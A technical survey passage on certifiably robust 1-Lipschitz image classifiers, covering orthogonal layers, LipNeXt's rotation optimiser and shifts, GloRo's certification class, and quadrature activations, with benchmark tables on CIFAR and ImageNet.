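Boissin and colleagues also tested whether published layers are 1-Lipschitz. The original HouseHolder activation, from 2022, lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2. A supposedly 1-Lipschitz network with ten of these activations in a row could have a constant of up to 32, which would invalidate its certificates. They raise a smaller concern about SOC, whose proof assumes that images wrap around at the edges, while its code pads them with zeros. The effect of this mismatch on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine.

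### What a stronger verifier could still gain

If a network's product bound is already exact, no tighter global Lipschitz bound exists. A verifier that analyzes each image separately could still certify a larger radius, because the radius computed from the exact constant can be smaller than the image's distance to the decision boundary.

How much the certified radius understates the distance to the decision boundary depends on the shape of the function. Suppose the final layers have orthonormal rows, so that the difference between any two class scores has a slope of exactly √2 almost everywhere. An attacker who always moves in the steepest direction reduces the margin M by √2 per unit of distance. If nothing interrupts this descent, the attacker reaches the decision boundary after a distance of M/√2, which is exactly the certified radius.

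A crease in the function can interrupt the descent. With the score |x| + 1, for example, an attacker moving towards x = 0 reaches a crease there and can't lower the score below 1. Every sorting activation can create creases, so a certificate can be too cautious even when the Lipschitz constant is exact. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to avoid this problem by making the score equal the distance to the decision boundary.

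Measuring accuracy under attack would put an upper limit on what a stronger verifier could certify, because no verifier can certify an image on which an attack succeeds. Prach and colleagues report neither attacks on their networks nor results from a stronger verifier. Certified accuracy still can't exceed clean accuracy.

| Dataset and best layer | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Largest possible gain |
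|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SOC | 76.9% | 66.3% | 10.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, SOC | 47.3% | 34.9% | 12.4 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LOT | 32.5% | 21.9% | 10.6 points |
| Imagenette, CPL | 86.5% | 82.4% | 4.1 points |

The real gain would probably be much smaller, because some of these images have adversarial examples within the radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues' estimates for a small MNIST network they trained with the product bound give a rough idea of how much smaller. They imply that the certificate understated the distance to the boundary by a factor of about 1.17, not counting the looseness of the product itself. If the same factor applied to an orthogonal CIFAR-10 network, a perfect verifier would add only images whose certified radius is now between about 31/255 and 36/255.

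A branch-and-bound verifier could measure the gain directly, at least on small networks. The larger of two values u and v is u + ReLU(v − u) and the smaller is v − ReLU(v − u), so any MaxMin network can be rewritten as a ReLU network. The verifier would then have to search over the possible orderings of each pair.

### Does the constraint cost expressive power?

The best CIFAR-10 network in the equal-time comparison has a clean accuracy of 76.9%, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. One explanation is that 1-Lipschitz networks can't represent good enough classifiers.

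Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same predictions, so requiring a function to be 1-Lipschitz doesn't limit which predictions it can make. In 2022, Béthune and colleagues argued along these lines that 1-Lipschitz classifiers can fit any decision boundary, and that the settings of the loss control the balance between accuracy and robustness.

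The loss matters because a 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its scores freely, as an ordinary network can. A common loss divides the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, we can calculate each image's influence on training on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Temperature | Correct, margin 0.5 | Wrong, margin −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
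| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Training at a low temperature concentrates on correcting mistakes, which favours clean accuracy, while training at a high temperature also keeps enlarging the margins of images that are already classified correctly. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy. Prach and colleagues used a temperature of 0.25 and tuned the loss for certified accuracy, so they gave up some clean accuracy deliberately.

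The rescaling argument shows that a suitable 1-Lipschitz function exists, but a particular architecture might not be able to represent it. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with sorting activations can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on a bounded region. Their proof runs networks side by side and uses MaxMin to select the larger or smaller output.

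However, the theorem limits the ℓ∞ norms of the weight matrices after the first layer, while the networks used for ℓ2 certificates limit the ℓ2 norms. The proof runs two networks side by side, which means stacking their first matrices. Stacking the matrix (1) on a copy of itself leaves the ℓ∞ norm at 1 but raises the ℓ2 norm to √2, so the proof does not carry over. Anil and colleagues left the ℓ2 case open, though they had found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate in practice.

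A more recent experiment supports this. *Sandwich Slice* (2026) fitted several kinds of 1-Lipschitz function to a target with slope 1 almost everywhere. Only the GroupSort network both matched the target's shape, explaining 99.99% of its variation, and used nearly all the permitted slope, reaching a gradient length of 0.995.

In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved that networks with residual ReLU layers like CPL can exactly represent every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 and made of finitely many linear pieces. Any such function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, and a residual layer can compute the maximum or minimum of two values.

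Murari and colleagues' first construction computes all the linear pieces at once in an initial layer whose norm is unbounded. If 100 pieces have nearly the same slope, that norm can be close to 10 even though the resulting function is 1-Lipschitz, and the product bound would then be nearly ten times too large. In practice, designers limit the initial layer's norm to 1, a case that Murari and colleagues note their theorem does not cover.

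The second construction has explicit limits on every layer and needs only d + 3 neurons per layer for d inputs. It keeps a copy of the input and computes the linear pieces one after another, storing the running maximum and minimum. The individual layers are not always 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, but together the limits guarantee that the whole network is. A function with many pieces needs many layers.

These theorems cover networks with one output, while a classifier has one output per class. Brau and colleagues know of no general ℓ2 result for several outputs. The theorems also don't show that training will find a good network of practical size.

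Training results suggest that the amount of data matters at least as much as expressive power. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. If the architecture were the main limit, more images should help much less. However, each further gain of that size needs twice as many images as the one before.

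## LipNeXt: an orthogonal network scaled to billions of parameters

In the equal-time comparison by Prach and colleagues, the largest 1-Lipschitz networks had about 100 million parameters and often did worse than medium-sized ones. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to 2 billion parameters, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was still rising at that size. Their optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal, and they replace convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. As of December 2026, LipNeXt appears to have the highest certified ℓ2 accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, excluding randomized smoothing. An October survey by Brau and colleagues lists no classifier with better results, though it doesn't rank methods.

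### Why earlier networks stopped improving

Ordinary image networks gain accuracy from depth by using residual blocks, each of which adds the output of a small subnetwork g to its own input. The usual Lipschitz bound for such a block is 1 + Lip(g), which is exact only if g's output points the same way as its input where g stretches it most. For example, if g multiplies its input by −0.5, the block computes 0.5x, so its true constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. These overestimates multiply across blocks.

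*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by making g a single convolution with no activation inside. The block x + Conv(x) is then a convolution too, so the power method can estimate its norm directly. A sorting activation follows each block. The network, LiResNet, has ordinary weights, and its training loss includes the product bound to keep that bound small. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255 for networks with 256 channels.

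| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| 36 | not reported | not reported | 66.9% |

LiResNet was the only design that improved with depth, but going from 18 blocks to 36 added just 0.3 points. Increasing the width from 64 channels to 512 helped a little more, raising certified accuracy from 64.6% to 66.9%, but it required about 64 times as many weights in each block.

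LiResNet also introduced the EMMA loss, which LipNeXt uses too. EMMA adds to each rival class's score the most that the rival could gain on the correct class within the radius the network already certifies against that rival, up to a chosen limit. Training therefore corrects a wrong prediction first and then gradually increases the required margin. With this loss, an 86-million-parameter LiResNet certified 35.0% of ImageNet at radius 36/255, with 45.6% clean accuracy. This was the first ImageNet result with a deterministic guarantee.

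Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) suggest in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the gains stopped because any looseness in the layers' bounds compounds with depth, so a penalty on the product of those bounds restricts a very deep network too much. LiResNet could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set even with about a dozen 512-channel blocks, though ordinary networks overfit it easily. They improved the network by adding eight wide orthogonal layers near the output instead of more convolutions.

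Orthogonal convolutions don't have this looseness, but Hu, Zou and colleagues could not easily fit the existing ones into memory for ImageNet-sized pictures. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, reduced the computation with a layer called BRO. It computes an orthogonal matrix from a tall, narrow matrix V of free parameters:

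W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, −1), for example, W swaps the two coordinates. Computing W requires inverting only a small matrix, with no infinite series to truncate. One BRO layer can't produce every orthogonal matrix, since W is always symmetric, but networks built from BRO layers did about as well as those built from more flexible layers.

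For convolutions, BRO, like the Cayley and LOT layers, still needs a matrix for every frequency, and symmetry only halves the work. Lai and colleagues' network, BRONet, certified 37.6% of ImageNet at 36/255, compared with 35.3% for a LiResNet they trained under similar conditions. The orthogonal layers contributed only 0.5 points of that gain. A different pooling step added another 0.5, and a loss that puts less weight on images with large margins added 1.3.

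### Rotating the weights

SOC, Cayley and BRO layers recompute their orthogonal matrices from free parameters at every training step. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and rotates it slightly at each step. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to X and η is the learning rate, the basic update is:

1. Compute XᵀG.
2. Keep only its skew-symmetric part, S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2.
3. Replace X with X·exp(−ηS/2).

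The symmetric part, which step 2 discards, would stretch or shrink X. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is orthogonal too. In practice, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson combine this update with Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight.

Computing the matrix exponential exactly at every training step takes too much computation. But large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001, so each rotation is small and the first few terms of the exponential's power series approximate it well enough. LipNeXt chooses the number of terms based on the size of the exponent A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

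| Size of A | Approximation of exp(A) |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | adds A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | adds A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | exact exponential |

SOC can't save work this way, because it exponentiates the whole parameter matrix and not just the latest change to it.

The shortened series leaves a small error. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in the plane, the first approximation in the table makes every vector longer by about one part in ten million. Each further step of this kind also lengthens vectors, so a thousand of them would add about 0.01%. A matrix with norm above 1 would make the certified radii slightly too large. At the end of each epoch, LipNeXt therefore computes the singular values of X and resets them all to 1, which gives the nearest orthogonal matrix.

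The optimiser also uses Lookahead, which averages the current weights with older ones every few steps. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For example, averaging I and −I gives zero. LipNeXt instead adds up the exponents of the updates made since the older matrix, halves the sum, and applies the resulting rotation to the older matrix. Without the end-of-epoch reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%, and without Lookahead it fell to 72.4%.

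The update adds at most five matrix multiplications per weight matrix, and the size of the matrices being multiplied depends on the number of channels but not on image size. This is the main saving over BRONet, which needs a matrix for every frequency.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

This update works on square matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt doesn't use them. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels at each position, and a shift moves information between positions. One sixteenth of the channels move one position up, and equal shares move down, left and right. The other three quarters stay in place. Values shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so the shift only reorders values and preserves length exactly.

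Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the shift with a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. If such a convolution preserves all distances, its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it only shifts its input and possibly changes the sign.

For a single row of pixels, the columns of the convolution's matrix are copies of the kernel at different positions, and any two columns of an orthogonal matrix are perpendicular. If the kernel has two or more nonzero entries, two of the copies can be placed so that only the first nonzero entry of one overlaps the last nonzero entry of the other. Their dot product is then the product of those two entries, which isn't zero, so the matrix isn't orthogonal. For the kernel (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.48.

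This argument needs a row at least about twice as long as the kernel. For kernels as wide as the image, the theorem as published is false. For example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves length on a row of three pixels. The published proof wrongly assumes that an inequality holds with equality. The error doesn't affect LipNeXt, because shifts preserve length regardless, and the theorem holds for the small kernels that image networks normally use. The theorem doesn't rule out orthogonal convolutions that mix channels, such as BCOP and SOC.

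A complete LipNeXt block computes

σ(M·Rᵀ·Shift(R(x + p)) + b).

R and M are orthogonal matrices, b is a bias, σ is the activation and p is a learned number for each position. R determines which combinations of channels move. A shift that wraps around treats all positions alike, so p helps the network distinguish them. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson measured the effect of each choice by changing it in a CIFAR-10 network.

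| Change | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| No shift | 53.6% |
| Shift every channel | 67.4% |
| No position term | 72.1% |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrapping around | 72.6% |
| MaxMin activation | 72.7% |
| Absolute value on every channel | 72.5% |

The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. It can do everything MaxMin can if orthogonal matrices come before and after it. Rotating the pair (u, v) by 45 degrees gives (u − v)/√2 and (u + v)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives max(u, v) and min(u, v).

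After the last block, ℓ2 pooling reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. Each pooled number has a steepest slope of exactly 1 and depends only on its own channel, so the pooling step has a Jacobian with orthonormal rows. The product bound is therefore exact almost everywhere from the first block to the pooled numbers. The bound for the whole network can still be somewhat loose, because the first layer widens the image into many more values than it started with.

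### Certified accuracy on small images

As with other 1-Lipschitz networks, certifying an image takes one run of the network and a division. The table gives CIFAR-10 results with and without extra training images from a generative model. The LiResNet in the table includes the additional orthogonal layers of Hu, Leino and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
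|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236M | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83M | no | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
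| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar size and without generated images, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points at 36/255 and by 3.4 points at 108/255. AOL and SLL are both better than LipNeXt at the largest radius, though AOL's clean accuracy is about ten points lower than LipNeXt's. SLL's lead may be larger than the table shows, since Hu, Leino and colleagues list the same network at 51.3%.

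The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson found that without extra data, enlarging the network further raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. They attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, the largest network does best at every radius.

On CIFAR-100 at 36/255, LipNeXt reaches 44.1% without generated images and 55.2% with them, compared with 40.2% and 49.1% for BRONet. On Tiny-ImageNet, it reaches 35.0% without generated images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list LiResNet at 26.2% on that dataset, but the original LiResNet paper reports 30.6%, which makes the improvement 4.4 points instead of 8.8.

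### ImageNet, and what more parameters buy

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained separate networks for radius 36/255 and radius 1, so the two results in each LipNeXt row come from different weights. Each pair of numbers gives clean and certified accuracy. The times are for one machine with eight H100 graphics processors.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 | Minutes per epoch |
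|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86M | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% | 17.8 |

At 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter network is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that has less than a twentieth as many parameters but was also trained on 2 million generated images. There are no published ImageNet results for LipNeXt trained with generated images. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads LiResNet by a larger margin, 8.2 points, and has more than twice its clean accuracy.

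LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. The 1-billion-parameter version takes less time per epoch than BRONet, partly because it can use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that graphics processors handle quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format and needed 32 bits, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers. LiResNet and BRONet trained on ImageNet for 400 epochs, which would take the largest LipNeXt about five days on one such machine. Low precision is also risky, because rounding can invalidate a Lipschitz certificate, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) demonstrates.

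Hu, Hu and Fredrikson tested how accuracy depends on the network's shape by training smaller and larger versions on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and certifying them at radius 1.

| 32 blocks: channels | Certified | 2,048 channels: blocks | Certified | 1B parameters: blocks × channels | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% | 8 × 8,192 | 28.6% |
| 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% | 16 × 5,792 | 29.2% |
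| 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% | 32 × 4,096 | 30.0% |
| 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% | 64 × 2,896 | 29.6% |
| 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% | 128 × 2,048 | 28.9% |

Doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 channels added 3.3 points, and doubling it again added 3.8. But depth stopped helping at about 64 blocks, so even with exact layer norms, adding depth doesn't help indefinitely. Width increases the parameter count faster than depth does, because doubling the channels quadruples the parameters. On the full dataset, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 at radius 1.

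Certified accuracy also falls as the number of classes grows. The 1-billion-parameter network certified 30.0% of images with 400 classes but 21.1% with all 1,000. Hu, Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern with LiResNet. Going from 100 classes to 1,000 lowered certified accuracy by about 30%, compared with about 10% for an ordinary network's accuracy. A certifiable network has to keep every pair of classes well apart, which is harder when there are more of them.

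### How much comes from generated images

Generated images raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any recent change of architecture. When Hu, Zou and colleagues added 1 million images from a diffusion model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, LiResNet's certified accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports gains of up to 5.28 points across four architectures. The extra images nearly closed the gap between training and test accuracy, and the gap was about the same with 1, 5 or 10 million of them.

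Hu, Leino and colleagues used a better generator and discarded the 20% of images that a separate classifier labeled with the least confidence. With 4 million images produced this way, LiResNet reached 78.1%, which is 8.3 points higher than the 69.8% Lai and colleagues measured for the same network without generated images. Replacing this LiResNet with the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt, also trained on generated images, adds another 3.6 points.

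The choice of layer matters even less when the extra images are used in training. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same basic architecture and trained each network with generated images and the same loss. All seven scored between 76.4% and 78.3%, although the networks whose layers use more memory had to have fewer of them.

LipNeXt's CIFAR results with generated data depend indirectly on outside data. They use images that Hu, Leino and colleagues released. The classifier that filtered those images had been trained on 940 million other photographs before the group adapted it to CIFAR-10.

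Generated images also help much less than real ones. Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about five points each time the number of real images doubled. Adding 4 million images to the original 50,000 is more than six doublings, which at that rate would add over 30 points. The actual gain was about eight points, equivalent to one or two doublings with real images. On ImageNet, which has over a million real training images, adding 2 million generated ones raised both LiResNet and BRONet by 3.1 points.

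### Randomized smoothing at radius 1

LipNeXt's 22.4% on ImageNet at radius 1 is well below the results that papers on randomized smoothing commonly report. The original Gaussian method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) already certified 37% on a sample of 500 test images. Samples are that small because smoothing needs about 100,000 extra network runs per image to keep the chance of a false certificate at 0.1%, as Hu, Zou and colleagues point out. Their LiResNet ran certification on all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute, with no chance of error from sampling. Smoothing is closely related to Lipschitz networks mathematically. Brau and colleagues explain that averaging any classifier over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives class probabilities that are 1/σ-Lipschitz after a fixed rescaling. This provides a known Lipschitz constant without restricting the layers, but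 the smoothed probabilities have no formula and must be estimated from random samples. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts both smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current state of the art for ℓ2 changes.

### Why not a transformer?

Very large models are usually transformers, which divide the input into pieces called tokens. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights themselves depend on products of tokens. As the token values grow, the output's sensitivity to the input grows without limit, so attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

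Three single-number tokens, 0, t and −t, are enough to show this. If each weight is proportional to the exponential of the product of two tokens, the new value of the first token changes with its old value at a rate of (2t² + 1)/3. This rate is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100.

Attention's slope can grow without limit because attention multiplies inputs by each other, so bounding the inputs also bounds the slope. Hu, Zou and colleagues blamed the softmax, the function that turns the products into weights, but *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax alone never stretches a change by more than a factor of ½ in any ℓp norm. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that attention is 1-Lipschitz, under the paper's norm and scaling, when all the vectors entering it have length 1. For longer vectors, the bound grows with the product of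 their lengths.

Several designs change attention. One replaces the products with negative squared distances, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant that increases with the number of tokens. LipsFormer replaces every component of a transformer with a Lipschitz version. At a 2025 workshop, Menon, Franco and Günnemann presented LipShiFT, a certifiably robust vision transformer that uses shifts. Other work is theoretical. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) proposes a new local bound, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies what such models can represent.

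None of this has produced competitive certificates so far. In Hu, Zou and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, a transformer with a Lipschitz form of attention reached 56.6% certified accuracy, compared with 66.9% for LiResNet. Replacing attention with fixed mixing weights and making the residual branches linear raised the transformer's accuracy to 63.3%, but both changes made it less like a transformer. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

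## Training ordinary layers until the product bound is tight: GloRo and quadrature networks

LipNeXt needs a special optimiser and omits convolutions to keep its layers orthogonal. A simpler approach leaves the weights unconstrained and includes the product bound in the training loss, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did in 2018 and as LiResNet does. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced GloRo, an influential network of this kind.

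### An extra class for "not certified"

GloRo adds one output to an ordinary classifier, which stands for "not certified". Let j be the predicted class, yᵢ the score of class i, and ε the radius to certify. Let Kᵢⱼ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference between scores i and j. The extra output has the score

max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + ε·Kᵢⱼ).

If the winning class scores higher than the extra class, no other class can overtake it within the radius, and the prediction is certified. Otherwise the extra class wins, and the prediction is not certified. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0.3 for truck. Every Kᵢⱼ is then at most √2. Using √2 as the bound, the extra class scores 1.78 at ε = 0.2, so the network's prediction of "cat" is certified. At ε = 0.4 the extra class scores 2.07, so the prediction is not certified.

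Training uses the usual classification loss on this enlarged list of classes, and "not certified" is never the correct label. The loss therefore penalises both wrong predictions and uncertified ones. Training can lower the extra score by widening the margin or by reducing Kᵢⱼ. GloRo computes Kᵢⱼ from the norms of the layers, so training to reduce it acts on every weight matrix in the network.

Leino and colleagues often got better results from a loss with two terms. The first is the ordinary loss without the extra class, and the second measures how much the class probabilities change when the extra class is added. A weight on the second term sets the balance between accuracy and robustness, and in several experiments they increased it during training.

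The earlier method of Tsuzuku and colleagues instead raised every wrong class's score when computing the loss. Leino and colleagues argue that this also penalises classes whose decision boundaries are far from the image. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, they list 38.1% certified accuracy for the earlier method and 58.4% for GloRo, though the two results come from different papers and set-ups.

GloRo computes the layer norms with the power method. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so GloRo starts from the vectors saved at the previous step and runs only a few iterations, five per update in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The resulting norms may be slightly too small, which does no harm during training. After training, the power method has to run until it converges, but only once per network.

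### Results in 2021

In the table, "under attack" means the accuracy remaining after a standard search for adversarial examples. BCP, the main competing method at the time, used ReLU.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | GloRo with MaxMin: clean | Under attack | Certified | GloRo with ReLU: certified | BCP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% | 51.9% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 51.0% | 51.3% |
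| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% | 15.6% | 20.1% |

Leino and colleagues' claim that GloRo matches or beats BCP even with ReLU holds on MNIST and roughly on CIFAR-10, but not on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ReLU version is 4.5 points behind. Much of GloRo's lead therefore came from the sorting activation, which BCP's analysis could not handle without changes.

GloRo's clearest advantage was that it needed little computation. On one RTX 3080 graphics processor, its CIFAR-10 network trained in about an hour and a half, compared with over two and a half hours for BCP. Running certification on all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds for GloRo, 5.8 seconds for BCP and more than ten hours for randomized smoothing, although smoothing certified more of the images (64.2%).

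A stronger verifier could raise the certified accuracy of GloRo's CIFAR-10 network by at most 10.8 points, the gap between its accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy. Orthogonal networks of the same period also had a gap: Leino and colleagues list 67.6% accuracy under attack and 59.1% certified accuracy for a Cayley network, and 64.4% and 58.7% for a BCOP network. Both had slightly higher certified accuracy than GloRo, so in 2021 the choice between imposing orthogonality and training against the product bound made little difference on CIFAR-10.

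### How much the bound tightened

Leino and colleagues compared the product bound with the steepest slope an optimiser could find between pairs of inputs. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the two. All the figures refer to differences between two scores.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: bound | Steepest slope found | GloRo: bound | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54,000 | 140 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
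| CIFAR-10 | 12 million | 1,100 | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22 million | 360 | 12.5 | 5.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the bound fell from about 10,000 times the steepest slope found to 1.4 times. The bound was looser on Tiny-ImageNet, but steep slopes are harder to find with more input coordinates, so the true constant may be well above 5.9.

After such training, even the exact global Lipschitz constant, which no semidefinite method is guaranteed to find, could add only about six points to the CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy. Any valid global bound must be at least as large as the slopes the search found, and Leino and colleagues calculate that using those slopes in place of the bound would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%.

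A local constant could in principle do better, since the steepest slope found near a test image averaged only 3.7. However, Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of images at radius ε, another function can give those images the same classes and certify them all with a single global constant. Its score is the distance to the boundary of a nearest-neighbour classifier, divided by ε, so it is equally steep everywhere. As with the similar function of Huster and colleagues, nothing guarantees that training can find it or that it would classify new images well.

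### Why minimising the product can make it exact

According to Kuang and colleagues, the bound tightens because a large network usually has many weight settings that compute almost the same function, some with much smaller product bounds than others. A penalty on the product lets training move towards the settings with smaller bounds without giving up accuracy.

They prove a version of this for a network of square matrices without activations, W_L · … · W₁, that must compute the identity function. The true Lipschitz constant is then 1. The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

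1. The product of the layer norms is 1, so the product bound is exact.
2. The product of the layer norms is as small as the requirement allows.
3. Every matrix has condition number 1, which means that it stretches all directions by the same factor.

The product bound can be loose even for two linear layers that together compute the identity. Suppose W₁ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone. W₂ then divides the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone. The norms are 10 and 1, so the product bound is 10, although the identity's Lipschitz constant is 1. In general, W₂ is the inverse of W₁, and its norm is 1 divided by the smallest stretch of W₁. The product bound is therefore the largest stretch of W₁ divided by its smallest, which is the condition number of W₁. It equals 1 only when W₁ stretches all directions equally.

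With more layers, the product of all the matrices except the last, W_L, must be the inverse of W_L. The product of their norms is at least the norm of that inverse, so the product of all the norms is at least the condition number of W_L. If that product is 1, then W_L has condition number 1, and the same argument applies to the remaining layers. A matrix with condition number 1 is an orthogonal matrix times a constant. In this setting, minimising the product bound with unconstrained weights produces the same kind of layer that orthogonal designs impose by formula.

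Kuang and colleagues treat the identity as representative of any invertible linear function, but the third condition does not carry over. If the network must double one coordinate and leave the other alone, its true constant is 2. The smallest possible product is also 2, for example when one layer doubles the coordinate and the others leave their input unchanged. Minimising the product still makes it equal to the true constant, but the layers can't all be multiples of orthogonal matrices.

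The theorem describes the minimum but does not show that training reaches it. It also leaves out activations, which are the harder part. A ReLU network that computes |x| with two neurons has a product bound of at least 2 no matter how its weights are scaled, so a penalty can lower the bound below 2 only by changing the function.

### Cosines and sines in place of ReLU

Kuang and colleagues therefore replace ReLU as well. Their quadrature activation turns each number x into the pair (cos x, sin x), so a layer with n values passes 2n values to the next layer.

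The pair (cos x, sin x) is a point on a circle of radius 1, at angle x. A small change in x moves the point an equal distance around the circle, because the derivative (−sin x, cos x) has squared length sin²x + cos²x = 1. Over longer distances, the straight line between two points on the circle is shorter than the arc, so the map can bring inputs closer together but never moves them farther apart. For example, 0 and 2π land on the same point. The activation is therefore 1-Lipschitz and, unlike ReLU, preserves the size of small changes at every input.

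The pair also makes hidden biases unnecessary, because

sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x.

A shifted sine is a weighted sum of an unshifted cosine and sine, so the bias b becomes part of the output weights. The product bound and LipSDP can then take it into account, whereas they ignore biases. For example, a network with two sine neurons that computes sin(x) + sin(x + π) has a true Lipschitz constant of 0 because the two terms cancel, but its weights are (1, 1) in both layers, so the product bound is 2. In the quadrature form, the weight on cos x is sin 0 + sin π = 0 and the weight on sin x is cos 0 + cos π = 0, so the product bound is 0.

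Not every cancellation becomes visible this way. If two separate neurons both receive x and the output subtracts one sine from the other, the function is again 0, but the product bound is still 2. Training has to remove this kind of looseness.

Each neuron also has a trainable scale λ and computes λ·cos(x/λ) and λ·sin(x/λ). The circle has radius λ, but the angle is x/λ, so a small step in x keeps its length. With λ = 10, the sine part is nearly a straight line near zero and maps 1 to 0.998. Training can therefore adjust how strongly each neuron bends its input without affecting the Lipschitz bound.

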